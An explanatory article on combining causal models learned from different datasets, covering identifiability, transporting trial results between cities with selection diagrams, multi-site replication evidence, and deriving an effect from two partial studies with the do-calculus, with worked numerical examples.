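# Combining causal models learned from different datasets

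## What it means to combine causal models

A causal model describes which variables affect which, in enough detail to compute the results of interventions. Researchers usually learn such a model from a single source, such as one trial, one survey, or one hospital's records. Combining causal models means using several of them to draw a conclusion that none supports alone. For example, a health agency may have a drug trial from one country but only patient records from the country where it wants to use the drug. An economist may have one survey that relates schooling to skills and another that relates skills to wages, but no dataset that includes both schooling and wages.

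Several disciplines work on this under different names. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, describe data fusion as "piecing together multiple datasets collected under heterogeneous conditions". Statisticians use the term "statistical matching" for merging files with different columns, and machine-learning researchers use "causal marginal problem" for the question of whether small causal models fit together into a larger one. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, list the synthesis of causal knowledge among a dozen open challenges and note that much research in the past few decades dealt with one study at a time.

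### Seeing and doing

A causal graph represents a causal model by drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Most of the assumptions are in the missing arrows, because an arrow from X to Y only allows for a direct effect of X on Y, possibly a tiny one, while a missing arrow rules it out.

The notation do(x) means setting a variable to the value x by intervention, rather than observing that value. P(y | x) is the share of people with outcome y among those who happened to have x, and P(y | do(x)) is the share who would have outcome y if everyone were given x.

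Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use an invented clinic to show how much the recovery rates in patient records can differ from the rates if everyone got the same treatment. The round numbers here are added for illustration. The clinic has 1,000 patients. Physicians give treatment A to the oldest 200 and treatment B to the other 800. The youngest 400 patients would recover under A, and only the youngest 300 would under B. In the records, nobody on A recovers, since all of them are old, while 300 of the 800 on B do, or 37.5%. B therefore looks better in the records, but giving everyone A would cure 400 people and giving everyone B would cure 300. Age is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and recovery that would make them correlate even if neither affected the other. In the graph, arrows run from age to treatment, from age to recovery, and from treatment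 to recovery.

The usual remedy is to compare treatments within each age group and then weight the groups by their share of the population. If z is age, this gives P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over z. This method would fail in this clinic even if the records included age, because no old patient received B and no young one received A. A second clinic with other prescribing habits could supply the missing comparisons, provided its patients respond to the two treatments as patients in the first clinic do. Most combinations of causal models require a similar assumption.

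An answer is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. In Bareinboim and Pearl's formal definition, any two models that satisfy the graph and generate the same data must also give the same answer to the question. One pair of models that violates this rule therefore proves that the answer is not identifiable. The clinic example gives such a pair if the records leave out age. Suppose that B works as before but A cures nobody. The records would still show 0 of 200 and 300 of 800, but giving A to everyone would cure no one instead of 400. More records from the same clinic would not distinguish these two possibilities.

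### What data can reveal about a graph

In the clinic example, the graph was known. Researchers often have to learn it, a task called causal discovery, and they do this mainly by using conditional independence. Two variables X and Z are conditionally independent given Y if learning X does not improve the guess about Z for someone who already knows Y. For example, suppose rainfall affects the number of flooded cellars downstream only through the level of a river. Rainfall and the number of flooded cellars are correlated, but for someone who already knows the river level, knowing the rainfall does not help predict how many cellars flood.

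Two independent causes of a common effect become dependent once we know whether the effect occurred. For example, a smoke alarm beeps if there is smoke or if its battery is weak. Smoke and weak batteries are independent, but if the alarm is beeping, learning that the battery is fresh makes smoke much more likely.

Such patterns sometimes determine the causal graph. In an example from Cinelli and colleagues, X and Y are independent of each other, but each is statistically dependent on Z. If no other variables are involved, the only graph that fits is X → Z ← Y. This conclusion assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects the causal graph and not an accidental cancellation. For example, exercise burns energy but also raises appetite. If these two effects on weight cancelled exactly, exercise and weight would be independent in the data even though exercise affects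 weight, and an analyst who assumed faithfulness would wrongly leave those effects out of the graph.

Most patterns are less informative. The chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply only that X and Z are independent given Y. Park and Lee call graphs Markov equivalent when they imply the same set of conditional independences, and no independence test on observational data can distinguish such graphs. They can still imply different effects of interventions. If rain raises the river and the river floods the cellars, holding the river low with a dam keeps the cellars dry and doesn't affect the rainfall. Under the reversed chain, the dam would change the rainfall. Basic physics rules out the reversed chain here, but the choice is much harder with three proteins in a cell or three answers in a questionnaire. Unmeasured common causes add more candidate graphs,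 and a partial ancestral graph records what can still be learned from independence patterns in that case.

Ribeiro and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion*, use the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto "no causes-in, no causes-out" to make the general point that collecting more observations is not enough to learn what an intervention would do.

### How sources differ

Sources can differ in population. The source is the population or study where researchers gathered the data, and the target is the population about which they want a conclusion. Cinelli and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, which doctors prescribed as a sleep aid until it turned out to cause birth defects when pregnant women took it. A causal effect is transportable if researchers can compute it for the target from the source data and what they know about the target. They can check this with selection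 diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark the variables whose mechanisms may differ between source and target. A sample can also misrepresent its own population. In studies of training programmes, for example, people with higher incomes report their earnings more often than people with lower incomes. Bareinboim and Pearl treat such selection as a separate problem. Differences in population are the main difficulty in applying a trial result from one city to another, and they also arise when researchers combine several partial studies to estimate one effect.

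Datasets also differ in design. A randomized experiment assigns treatment by chance, so confounders don't influence who gets it, but experiments tend to enrol narrow groups of willing participants. Observational datasets are larger and broader, but they leave the choice of treatment to patients, doctors or circumstances. Some experiments also randomize a variable other than the one of interest. Bareinboim and Pearl point out that researchers can't set a person's cholesterol level directly but can randomize diet, which under some causal graphs is enough to recover the effect of cholesterol on heart disease. Design is the main difference in the comparison of combined estimates with randomized trials and in the case of HDL cholesterol.

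Finally, sources differ in the variables they record. Variable sets overlap when datasets share some variables but other variables appear in only one dataset. The reasons are often practical. *Statistical matching of non-Gaussian data* (Ahfock, Pyne and McLachlan, 2019) considers flow cytometry, a technique for measuring single cells in which technical limits keep researchers from recording every variable on every cell. *Statistical Matching via Schrödinger Bridge beyond Conditional Independence* (Koo, Lim and Sohn, 2026) mentions privacy rules that remove the identifiers that could link a person's records across files.

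*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes that two datasets without a shared variable give no information on how the variables in one depend on those in the other. But overlap does not guarantee an answer, even when every pair of variables is measured together. Janzing (2023), in *Causal Insights from Merging Data Sets*, points out that the distributions of every pair among three variables do not determine their joint distribution. For example, two of the variables could be fair coin flips, and the third could be 1 exactly when the coins differ. Each pair then looks independent, as it would with three separate coins, but any two of the variables determine the third.

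Missing variables are the main obstacle to predicting correlations between variables never measured together, joining causal graphs from two hospital cohorts, and testing causal discovery for contradictions. Predicting long-term effects from short experiments involves differences in both study design and measured variables, since the experiment records only a surrogate, an early outcome used to predict the effect on a later one. AI systems that merge causal claims from text or do scientific research can face all of these differences at once.

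### Why the data do not settle a combination

Suppose one dataset records X and Y, which correlate at 0.6, and another records Y and Z, which also correlate at 0.6. Both datasets come from the same population and are so large that sampling error is negligible. What is the correlation between X and Z?

Anything from −0.28 to 1.0. The blog post *when is correlation transitive* gives the general bounds and a short proof. Rescale all three variables to mean 0 and variance 1. Then X can be split into a part that follows Y and a remainder R uncorrelated with Y, so that X = 0.6Y + 0.8R, and likewise Z = 0.6Y + 0.8S. The factor 0.8 is there to bring the variance back to 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Multiplying out gives

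corr(X, Z) = 0.36 + 0.64 · corr(R, S).

Neither dataset contains both remainders, so corr(R, S) may be any number from −1 to 1, inclusive. A million more rows in each dataset would not narrow the interval. If the two known correlations are equal, the third is certain to be positive only when they exceed about 0.71.

Causal assumptions can determine the missing correlation between X and Z, even though the two were never measured together. In *Reinterpreting causal discovery as the task of predicting unobserved joint statistics*, Janzing, Faller and Vankadara (2023) suppose that X causes Y, that Y causes Z, and that neither pair has a common cause. The whole graph must then be the chain X → Y → Z. A direct arrow from X to Z would make X a common cause of Y and Z, and so would a hidden common cause of X and Z, because it would also affect Y through X. In the chain, X and Z are independent given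 Y. In a linear model, the remainders R and S are therefore uncorrelated, and the correlation between X and Z is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Other graphs also fit both datasets but lead to different conclusions. The table is for linear effects, no hidden common causes, and variables measured in units of their standard deviation. The arrow from Y to Z has strength 0.3 in the second-to-last row and 0.9 in the last, which keeps the Y–Z correlation at 0.6 in both.

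| Graph | X–Z correlation | Change in Z if an experimenter raises X by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0.36 | 0 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.36 | 0 |
| X → Y ← Z | 0 | 0 |
| X → Y → Z, plus X → Z with strength 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| X → Y → Z, plus X → Z with strength −0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A guess of 0.36 seems fair for someone who knows nothing about the causal structure. It is the middle of the interval, and the same blog post proves that it is the average over all arrangements of three variables with the given correlations, if one counts every direction in space as equally likely. But the cases being averaged include 0.04 and 0.68, and someone who knows that X and Z are independent causes of Y should answer 0.

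Statisticians have long made the same choice by convention. Ahfock and colleagues write that, for normally distributed data, the covariance of the two variables never observed together is "the only non-identifiable parameter", and that the most common way to set its value is to assume the two are independent given the shared variable. In the example, this again gives 0.36. The assumption can be badly wrong when the data come from a mixture, such as a blood sample containing several types of cell. Ahfock and colleagues find that the two variables are then likely to remain dependent even given the shared one. In the blood sample, cell type acts much like an unmeasured confounder.

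Koo and colleagues object that the convention also defeats the purpose of many mergers, because under it the imported variable cannot improve any prediction that the shared variable already allows. Their method starts from conditional independence and shifts probability towards pairs of values that a cost function rates as compatible. They prove that, for normally distributed data, some strength of shift recovers the true joint distribution exactly. But when the cost function comes from the two separate files, the proof requires the dependence that remains after accounting for the shared variable to have the same sign as the dependence that runs through it. The sign of the remaining dependence cannot be determined from the separate files. Choosing the strength also takes outside information, such as a small sample in which all the variables appear together. The method therefore replaces conditional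 independence with a weaker assumption and a little extra data, which is often worthwhile.

Combining results can also expose errors. If the two correlations were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the third would have to be at least 0.62, so if a third dataset gave 0.2, the three correlations could not all describe the same population. Causal models constrain each other more tightly than correlations do. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen, Kübler and colleagues, 2022) takes two small models, each compatible with its own dataset, and requires that they fit into one larger model. This requirement alone rules out some of the models that either dataset would have allowed.

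### Three questions and the back-test

Any combined conclusion raises three separate questions: whether the answer is identifiable, whether the assumptions are true, and whether there are enough data. People often confuse them, but answering one does not answer the others.

Identifiability is a mathematical question. The two datasets determine the X–Z correlation only under an assumption such as the chain. For a large class of problems, procedures can determine from the graph whether a quantity is identifiable. When these procedures fail, Bareinboim and Pearl write, fusion is infeasible "regardless of the sample size".

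The assumptions are claims about the world, so mathematics cannot show whether they are true. Cinelli and colleagues call identifying assumptions untestable by nature, while Bareinboim and Pearl stress that a graph has implications that can be tested statistically. They disagree less than they seem to, because data can refute a graph that implies an independence the data do not show, but cannot distinguish between graphs with identical implications. Choosing among those graphs requires knowledge of the subject. It also helps to ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to matter. In the 1950s some statisticians suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated in 1959 that such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to account for the association, which most experts thought implausible.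 In the three-variable example, a direct arrow of strength 0.1 from X to Z would change the answer from 0.36 to about 0.42.

The amount of data affects only the error that remains once the other two matters are settled. With 100 normally distributed observations in each file, the chain's prediction of 0.36 has a margin of error of about 0.11. With 10,000 in each, the margin falls to about 0.01, but this is not evidence that the chain is correct.

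A back-test checks a method by having it predict something already known or held out, then comparing the prediction with the answer. Here, that would require a third dataset that records X and Z and that the analyst did not use when combining the other two. Janzing and colleagues propose judging causal discovery in general by such predictions, because datasets with a known true graph are rare and many interventions are impossible or hard even to define (it is unclear what intervening on a person's age would mean). They are willing to give up the search for a true graph and prefer whichever graph predicts best, even if it omits weak influences that exist.

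A back-test addresses only one of the three questions, whether the assumptions are true, and it is better at refuting them than confirming them. A held-out correlation near 0 would refute the chain. A back-test doesn't address identifiability, and it also needs enough data. If all three files had 100 rows, a held-out correlation of 0.5 would still be compatible with the predicted 0.36.

A success is harder to interpret, because the reversed chain and the fork also predict 0.36. Janzing and colleagues accept this and give equivalent graphs the same score. But someone deciding whether to act on X needs to know which graph is right, and a back-test on correlations alone cannot distinguish them. Janzing suggests, as a working hypothesis, that this limitation is less severe if the held-out data include a variable that records a randomized intervention. In a trial that raises X by one standard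 deviation, the chain predicts that Z will rise by 0.36, whereas the fork predicts no change.

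## Carrying a trial result from one city to another

Suppose researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles, and officials in New York want to know what the same treatment would do there. New York has no trial of its own, only records of who took the treatment and how they fared, and unmeasured confounders make those records unreliable for estimating the effect. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) uses this example to work out what the officials would have to know before relying on the Los Angeles result. In the simplest version, the cities differ only in that New Yorkers are older on average.

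The age difference matters if the treatment affects young and old people differently. Suppose it raises a health score by 2 points in young people and 10 points in old people, and that Los Angeles is 70% young and 30% old, while New York is 40% young and 60% old. The average effect in the Los Angeles trial is then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 points. If New Yorkers respond as Angelenos of the same age do, the average effect in New York is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 points, about 55% larger.

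### The selection diagram

The causal graph for this example has an arrow from age to treatment, because older people seek treatment more often, and arrows from both age and treatment to the outcome. Outside the trial, a hidden common cause also connects treatment and outcome. The analyst turns the graph into a selection diagram by adding a marker S with an arrow into age. S stands for whatever gives New York a different age mix.

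An arrow from S marks a mechanism that may differ between the cities. This diagram has no arrow from S to the outcome, which means assuming that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. An arrow from S to treatment would not stop the result from carrying over. New Yorkers may be more willing than Angelenos to take the treatment, but randomization keeps such preferences from affecting the trial's result.

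The formula follows from the diagram in three steps. Let z be age, and let a star mark quantities that refer to New York. Splitting the New York effect by age gives

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P\*(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | do(x)), summed over z.

In the diagram, every route from S to the outcome passes through age or through treatment. For someone whose age is known and whose treatment the experimenter has set, the city therefore gives no further information about the outcome, and the trial's P(y | do(x), z) can replace P\*(y | do(x), z). The treatment also cannot change anyone's age, so P\*(z | do(x)) is simply P\*(z), the age mix of New York. The result is

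P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

The trial supplies the first factor and a New York census supplies the second. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this looks at first like the standardization demographers have practised for a century. They add an account of when it is legitimate to treat the age-specific effects as the same in both places.

Analysts can apply the formula by reweighting the trial. Each old participant counts 0.6/0.3 = 2 times and each young one 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 times, so the weighted trial has the same age mix as New York. Alternatively, they can fit a model that predicts the effect from age and average its predictions over New Yorkers. Doubly robust estimators combine the weights and the model, and give the right answer in large samples if either is correct. None of these methods can correct an error in the diagram.

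### Why reweighting can be wrong

Suppose now that neither city recorded age, but both recorded how well people read. Reading skill does not affect treatment or outcome and is only a proxy for age, since older people tend to read better. Of every 100 Angelenos, 28 read well, and the average effect is 8 points among them and 3 points among the other 72. In New York, 46 of every 100 people read well. Reweighting the trial by reading skill gives 0.46 × 8 + 0.54 × 3 = 5.3 points for New York.

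Whether the trial result needs any correction for New York depends on why New Yorkers read better. They may have the same age mix as Angelenos but learn to read well earlier in life, or they may be older but read exactly as well as Angelenos of the same age. The table shows both possibilities.

| Per 100 people | Young, read well | Young, others | Old, read well | Old, others | True average effect |
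|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 7 | 63 | 21 | 9 | 4.4 |
| New York, if people learn earlier | 25 | 45 | 21 | 9 | 4.4 |
| New York, if people are older | 4 | 36 | 42 | 18 | 6.8 |

Reading skill has the same distribution in both versions of New York, so reweighting by it gives the same wrong answer, 5.3, in both. If New Yorkers learn earlier, S points at reading skill, which has no influence on the outcome, and the right formula is P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)), with no adjustment. If New Yorkers are older, S points at age, and reweighting by reading skill removes only part of the error. No formula that uses reading skill alone is correct in this case, so the analyst needs data on people's ages.

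In the remaining version, the recorded variable is a biomarker, such as blood pressure, that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the outcome. Suppose 70% of treated people in Los Angeles end up with normal pressure but only 45% in New York, compared with 20% of untreated people in both cities. Treated people score 12 on average if their pressure is normal and 4 if it is high, while untreated people score 10 and 2. The effect in Los Angeles is then (0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4) − (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2) = 6 points.

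An analyst who followed the age formula would compare treated and untreated people with the same blood pressure. The difference is 2 points at normal pressure and 2 at high pressure, so every possible reweighting gives an answer of 2. This leaves out the benefit that the treatment brings by lowering blood pressure. The correct formula weights each treatment group by the blood pressures found among New Yorkers who receive that treatment:

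P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x).

For New York, the formula gives (0.45 × 12 + 0.55 × 4) − 3.6 = 4 points. The factor P\*(z | x) comes from New York's ordinary records, so the formula requires that nothing unmeasured affects both who takes the treatment and their blood pressure. A second trial in New York, measuring only blood pressure, would remove the need for that assumption. A hidden common cause of blood pressure and outcome would still be a problem. Among people with the same treatment and blood pressure, living in New York would be a clue to the hidden cause, and so to the outcome, for the same reason that a beeping alarm makes smoke and weak batteries dependent.

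Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one, because the right formula depends on how a difference between populations arose. Larger diagrams require reasoning that is too intricate to do by eye. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), by the same two researchers, gives a procedure that finds a formula whenever one exists and otherwise reports that none does. The formulas can also save effort by showing which variables researchers don't need to measure.

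### Predicting one site from another

When the same experiment has been run at many sites, researchers can test reweighting directly by using one site's data to predict the effect at another, then checking the prediction against the effect measured there. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) did this with two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same psychology experiments. The data cover 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses.

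For every pair of sites that tested the same hypothesis, the researchers used the full data from the source site but only the participants' characteristics from the target site, such as age, gender, education, income and political views. From these they computed a range that should contain the target's estimate 95% of the time. Ranges that ignored the differences between sites missed the estimate too often. Ranges from two standard methods of adjusting for these characteristics also missed too often, and in some cases did worse than ranges with no adjustment, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Adjustment also did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the target's.

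This is a fairly favourable setting for transport because the laboratories followed a common protocol, and one of the two projects invited only laboratories whose participants were expected to show the original finding. But demographic variables often predict little about the results of psychology experiments, and reweighting by age hardly changes the estimate when the effect hardly varies with age.

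A job-training course could plausibly help some kinds of people much more than others, so its effect might vary between sites because their participants differ. *Is it who you are or where you are?* (Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2021) tested this by reanalysing three large American welfare-to-work experiments from 1988 to 1994, with 69,399 participants at 59 sites in seven states. Each site had randomly assigned people to attend a training programme or be barred from it, then followed their employment and earnings for two years. The researchers reweighted every site to the same mix of participants, using 23 characteristics recorded before the trial, including past earnings, number of children and whether they had finished high school. This should have made the effects similar if the mix had caused the different results, but by one of their measures the mix explained only about 10% of the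 variation between sites. The rest presumably reflects the sites themselves, such as local conditions, or unrecorded characteristics of the participants.

Replications of behavioural experiments provide a third piece of evidence. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler, 2023) compared original studies with direct replications and found little sign that recorded differences between participants explained the different results. In some cases the data were too noisy to tell, and in others there was strong evidence that unrecorded factors mattered.

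Kern and colleagues reported a result in 2016 that looks more encouraging. They tested similar methods on another multi-site dataset and found that the adjusted predictions were unbiased when averaged over sites. This does not contradict the other findings, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Officials who have to decide about one particular city could still get a wrong prediction for it.

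Researchers have also used real data to carry a trial result between New York and Los Angeles, though in the opposite direction. Moving to Opportunity was a randomized trial that offered families in public housing in five American cities a voucher to move to a less poor neighbourhood. *Improving efficiency in transporting average treatment effects* (2023) studies behavioural problems in children who were five or younger when their families joined, 10 to 15 years later. The sample had about 1,200 children in New York and 850 in Los Angeles.

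| Effect of moving with the voucher on behavioural problems | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in New York | −0.0245 | −0.0589 to 0.0095 |
| Observed in Los Angeles | 0.0012 | −0.0364 to 0.0387 |
| Predicted for Los Angeles from New York | 0.0295 | −0.1022 to 0.1611 |

The prediction in the last row comes from an existing method that adjusts for all the recorded family characteristics. It missed the Los Angeles estimate by 0.028. Assuming that Los Angeles would match New York would have missed by 0.026, so adjustment did not improve accuracy. The prediction's interval is almost four times as wide as New York's. It easily includes the Los Angeles estimate, but it also includes a large benefit and a large harm, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether the assumptions hold. It does show that adjusting for many variables when transporting a result can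 remove most of the precision of a medium-sized trial.

Other analyses of the same trial gave mixed results. *Nonparametric estimators of interventional (transported) direct and indirect effects* (2022) examines the part of the voucher's effect on teenage girls that runs through intermediate variables such as neighbourhood poverty. With neighbourhood poverty as the only such variable, the prediction for Boston was closer to the effect observed in Los Angeles than to Boston's own. A prediction that accounted for differences in family characteristics and in the intermediate variables came close to Boston's observed effect. *A novel decomposition to explain heterogeneity in observational and randomized studies* (2022) notes that family characteristics and use of the voucher had explained some, but not all, of the differences between cities in adolescent depression and anxiety. The analysts left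 out Baltimore, where another housing programme was running at the time. In a selection diagram, that programme would be an arrow from S directly into the outcome.

These tests count against the diagram in which the only relevant differences between sites are the characteristics that researchers usually record. Analysts assume this diagram, often without drawing it, when they reweight a trial by demographics. The tests don't refute the transport formula, which is a theorem.

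Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler suggest another use for the recorded characteristics. They measure how far two sites differ on a typical characteristic, in standard deviations, and assume that the part of the difference these characteristics don't explain, in its own standard deviations, is no larger. Ranges built on this rule contained the target's estimate about 95% of the time for most hypotheses, and they were much narrower than ranges based on worst-case assumptions. They reason that participants differ between laboratories because of many small accidents, which affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics about equally. Relying on the rule would be unwise when one large difference dominates, for example when one study recruits students and the other middle-aged people.

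### What the analyst has to know

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright raised a more basic objection in a 2018 paper on randomized trials. Trials are appealing largely because they can estimate an effect without anyone knowing the causal structure. They argue that this advantage disappears when someone applies the result to a new place, because the analyst then needs to know which causes the two places share. The analyst must already have this knowledge to draw a selection diagram.

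Pearl and Bareinboim call the knowledge needed to transfer a result "admittedly, more demanding" than what an ordinary causal graph takes, since the analyst must judge two populations instead of one. But they reply that any transfer depends on such judgements, whether or not anyone writes them down, and complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The analyst also has to say only where the cities may differ, not by how much. In *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), a commentary on Deaton and Cartwright, Pearl agrees that trials deserve less deference than they get and notes that observational studies at least examine people in their natural surroundings.

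The reply is logically sound, but the multi-site results suggest that the necessary knowledge is often missing. Lu and colleagues had 23 well-chosen variables and still could not account for most of the variation. An analyst who doubts the diagram can still calculate how much an error would change the answer. In the age example, the answer would fall from 6.8 to 5.6 if old New Yorkers gained 8 points instead of 10.

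Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie claimed in a popular book that the new methods could handle situations that "would have appeared hopeless before". The statistician Andrew Gelman raises a different objection in a blog post, *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019). He says these situations would not have appeared hopeless to statisticians who knew regression with interactions, poststratification and multilevel models. An interaction lets the effect of treatment vary with age, and poststratification then averages the age-specific effects over the target city's age mix. Together they give the 6.8 in the age example.

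Unlike the formula, multilevel models let cities be partly similar and use the data to help estimate how much the effects vary between them. They treat the true effects in different cities as draws from a common distribution. Suppose that trials in many cities average 5 points, that the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 between cities, and that the Los Angeles trial reports 8 points with a standard error of 2. The model weights the Los Angeles result and the general average equally and estimates 6.5 for Los Angeles. For a city without a trial, it predicts 5, plus or minus about 4.

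Gelman and Bareinboim debated this in an exchange that Gelman published as *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models*. Gelman argued that results from one population can always inform an estimate for a related one, and that the practical question is what information distinguishes the two. Bareinboim objected that when the data do not identify an effect, a Bayesian estimate stays spread over a range however large the sample, and its shape within that range depends on the analyst's prior assumptions. He challenged advocates of multilevel models to solve the reading-skill example. Gelman answered that he found live applications more convincing than toy examples, and cared more about pooling the information well than about guarantees of unbiasedness.

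The evidence favours Gelman on the question of degree. A diagram with no arrow from S to the outcome sets the remaining variation between cities to exactly zero, and the multi-site tests found plenty of it. But a multilevel model can estimate that variation only from trials in several cities. With a trial in Los Angeles alone, the analyst has to judge how large it is, using the kind of prior knowledge that Deaton and Cartwright had in mind. Bareinboim's example is also still a valid objection. A model that uses reading skill to predict the effect will centre on 5.3 for New York, whether the true effect is 4.4 or 6.8. Allowing for a lot of variation between cities could widen the range enough to include both values, but it would not show which is right.

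Many applied statisticians use potential outcomes instead of diagrams or Gelman's models. In this approach, each person has one outcome with treatment and another without it, and researchers see only one of them. Li (2026) sets out the two standard conditions for transport in *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes*. Mean exchangeability, which Li takes from work by Dahabreh and colleagues, requires that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average potential outcomes in the trial and in the target. Positivity requires that every kind of person in the target could have appeared in the trial.

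In the age example, these conditions lead to the same formula as the diagram. Bareinboim and Pearl consider the two approaches logically equivalent but say they differ in how easily researchers can scrutinize the assumptions. In the reading-skill example, for instance, mean exchangeability would require good readers to respond the same on average in both cities. But they gain an average of 8 points in Los Angeles and either 5.7 or 9.3 in New York, depending on why New Yorkers read better. Someone thinking only about good readers could easily miss this difference, but it is fairly easy to see in a diagram that includes age. An advantage of the potential outcomes approach is that mean exchangeability concerns only averages, so an analyst with good reasons to believe it does not need to settle the rest of the graph. It is still a strong assumption, and Lu and colleagues chose not to make it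 because it would have ruled out the differences between sites that they wanted to measure.

Positivity gets less attention in the dispute but often fails. If the Los Angeles trial had enrolled nobody over 80, its data would not determine the effect in that group. In Li's farming example, researchers wanted to know how much rotating maize with soybeans raises maize yields across part of the American Midwest, but they had field experiments at only 11 locations, none in Indiana or Michigan. They also had satellite estimates of yields for the whole region, though these could be biased. Li's method uses the satellite data to estimate the benefit of rotation everywhere, corrects those estimates with a regression fitted to the field experiments, and averages the corrected values over the region. The result is the region's average effect if mean exchangeability holds and the same simple correction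 works everywhere, including in the two states where there are no experiments to check it.

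## Building one effect from several partial studies

A health agency wants to know how many patients with high blood pressure would be in good health after a year if it gave all of them a diuretic. It has no data of its own, and no other region has tried this policy. Park and Lee give an abstract example in which two partial studies together determine the answer to this kind of question, though neither is sufficient alone. The drugs, regions and numbers used here to illustrate it are fictional.

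Let A be whether a patient takes the diuretic, B whether their blood pressure is normal or high a month later, C whether the doctor then adds another drug, and Y whether the patient is in good health after a year. The agency can supply the diuretic but cannot tell doctors when to prescribe the add-on. The North region has only patient records, while the South region ran a trial that randomly assigned both drugs.

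The causal graph has an arrow from each of these variables to every later one. It also has two hidden common causes: diet, which affects both blood pressure and later health, and health-consciousness, which makes patients more likely both to ask for the diuretic and to stay healthy. Doctors decide on the add-on knowing only the patient's blood pressure and whether the patient takes the diuretic. Each region differs from the target in one mechanism, which a selection diagram would mark. Patients in North pay for the diuretic themselves, so different people take it. Doctors in South follow a different guideline for the add-on.

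We can't learn the diuretic's effect from North's records, because the people who take it would be healthier even without it. South's trial measures health under every combination of the two drugs, but it doesn't show how often doctors in the target region would choose each combination.

### Deriving the formula

The do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Bareinboim and Pearl state them as conditions on the graph, which in words are roughly these:

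| Rule | What an analyst may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add or drop an observation | It gives no further information about the outcome |
| 2 | Exchange setting a variable for observing it | Nothing links the variable to the outcome except its own effects |
| 3 | Add or drop an intervention | It has no effect on the outcome |

Each condition must hold given all the other variables set or observed in the expression. "Outcome" means the variable being predicted, so it can be blood pressure in one step and health in another.

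The derivation starts by splitting the answer over the possible blood pressures and add-on decisions, which takes only ordinary probability. A star marks the target, and every sum runs over b and c:

P\*(y | do(a)) = Σ P\*(b | do(a)) P\*(c | do(a), b) P\*(y | do(a), b, c).

By Rule 3, P\*(b | do(a)) equals P\*(b | do(a, c)), because doctors prescribe the add-on after measuring blood pressure, so intervening on that decision cannot change the measurement.

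Rule 2 turns P\*(c | do(a), b) into P\*(c | a, b). Doctors respond the same way to the diuretic and the blood pressure whether the agency or the patient chose the diuretic, so ordinary records show how they would respond under the new policy.

Rule 2 also turns P\*(y | do(a), b, c) into P\*(y | do(a, c), b). Among patients with the same diuretic status and blood pressure, doctors have no further information on which to base the add-on. Those who get it are therefore otherwise like those who don't, as if a trial had assigned it. The factors for blood pressure and health now refer to the same intervention and combine into one:

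P\*(y | do(a)) = Σ P\*(c | a, b) P\*(b, y | do(a, c)).

Rule 1 brings in the two regions, because the region where a patient lives is also an observation. For someone whose diuretic status and blood pressure are known, learning that they live in North doesn't help predict the add-on. South's guideline likewise makes no difference once the trial has set both drugs. Writing 1 for North and 2 for South gives the final formula:

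P\*(y | do(a)) = Σ P¹(c | a, b) P²(b, y | do(a, c)).

The table contains every input to the formula. The last column comes from North's records, and the others come from South's trial. In that trial, patients with and without the add-on had the same blood pressures, as Rule 3 requires.

| Diuretic | Blood pressure | Patients per 100 | Healthy without add-on | Healthy with add-on | Given add-on in North |
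|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Normal | 60 | 48 | 45 | 10% |
| Yes | High | 40 | 10 | 24 | 90% |
| No | Normal | 20 | 14 | 13 | 10% |
| No | High | 80 | 24 | 52 | 90% |

If everyone takes the diuretic, the number of healthy patients per 100 is 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 45 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 24 = 70.3. If nobody does, it is 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 13 + 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 52 = 63.1. The diuretic therefore raises the share of healthy patients by about 7 percentage points.

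The diuretic's effect would be much larger in South. If doctors there give the add-on to 10% of patients regardless of blood pressure, the diuretic raises the share from 40.7% to 59.1%, about 18 points. In the target, doctors give the add-on to most patients whose blood pressure stays high, so the diuretic makes less difference.

Averaging the two regions' results would give 7 points only by luck. Bareinboim and Pearl criticize the usual way of combining studies on these grounds, because it weights each study's estimate by its precision and averages out the differences between studies. The formula instead uses the differences in design, taking from each region only what can be estimated there.

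### The general procedure

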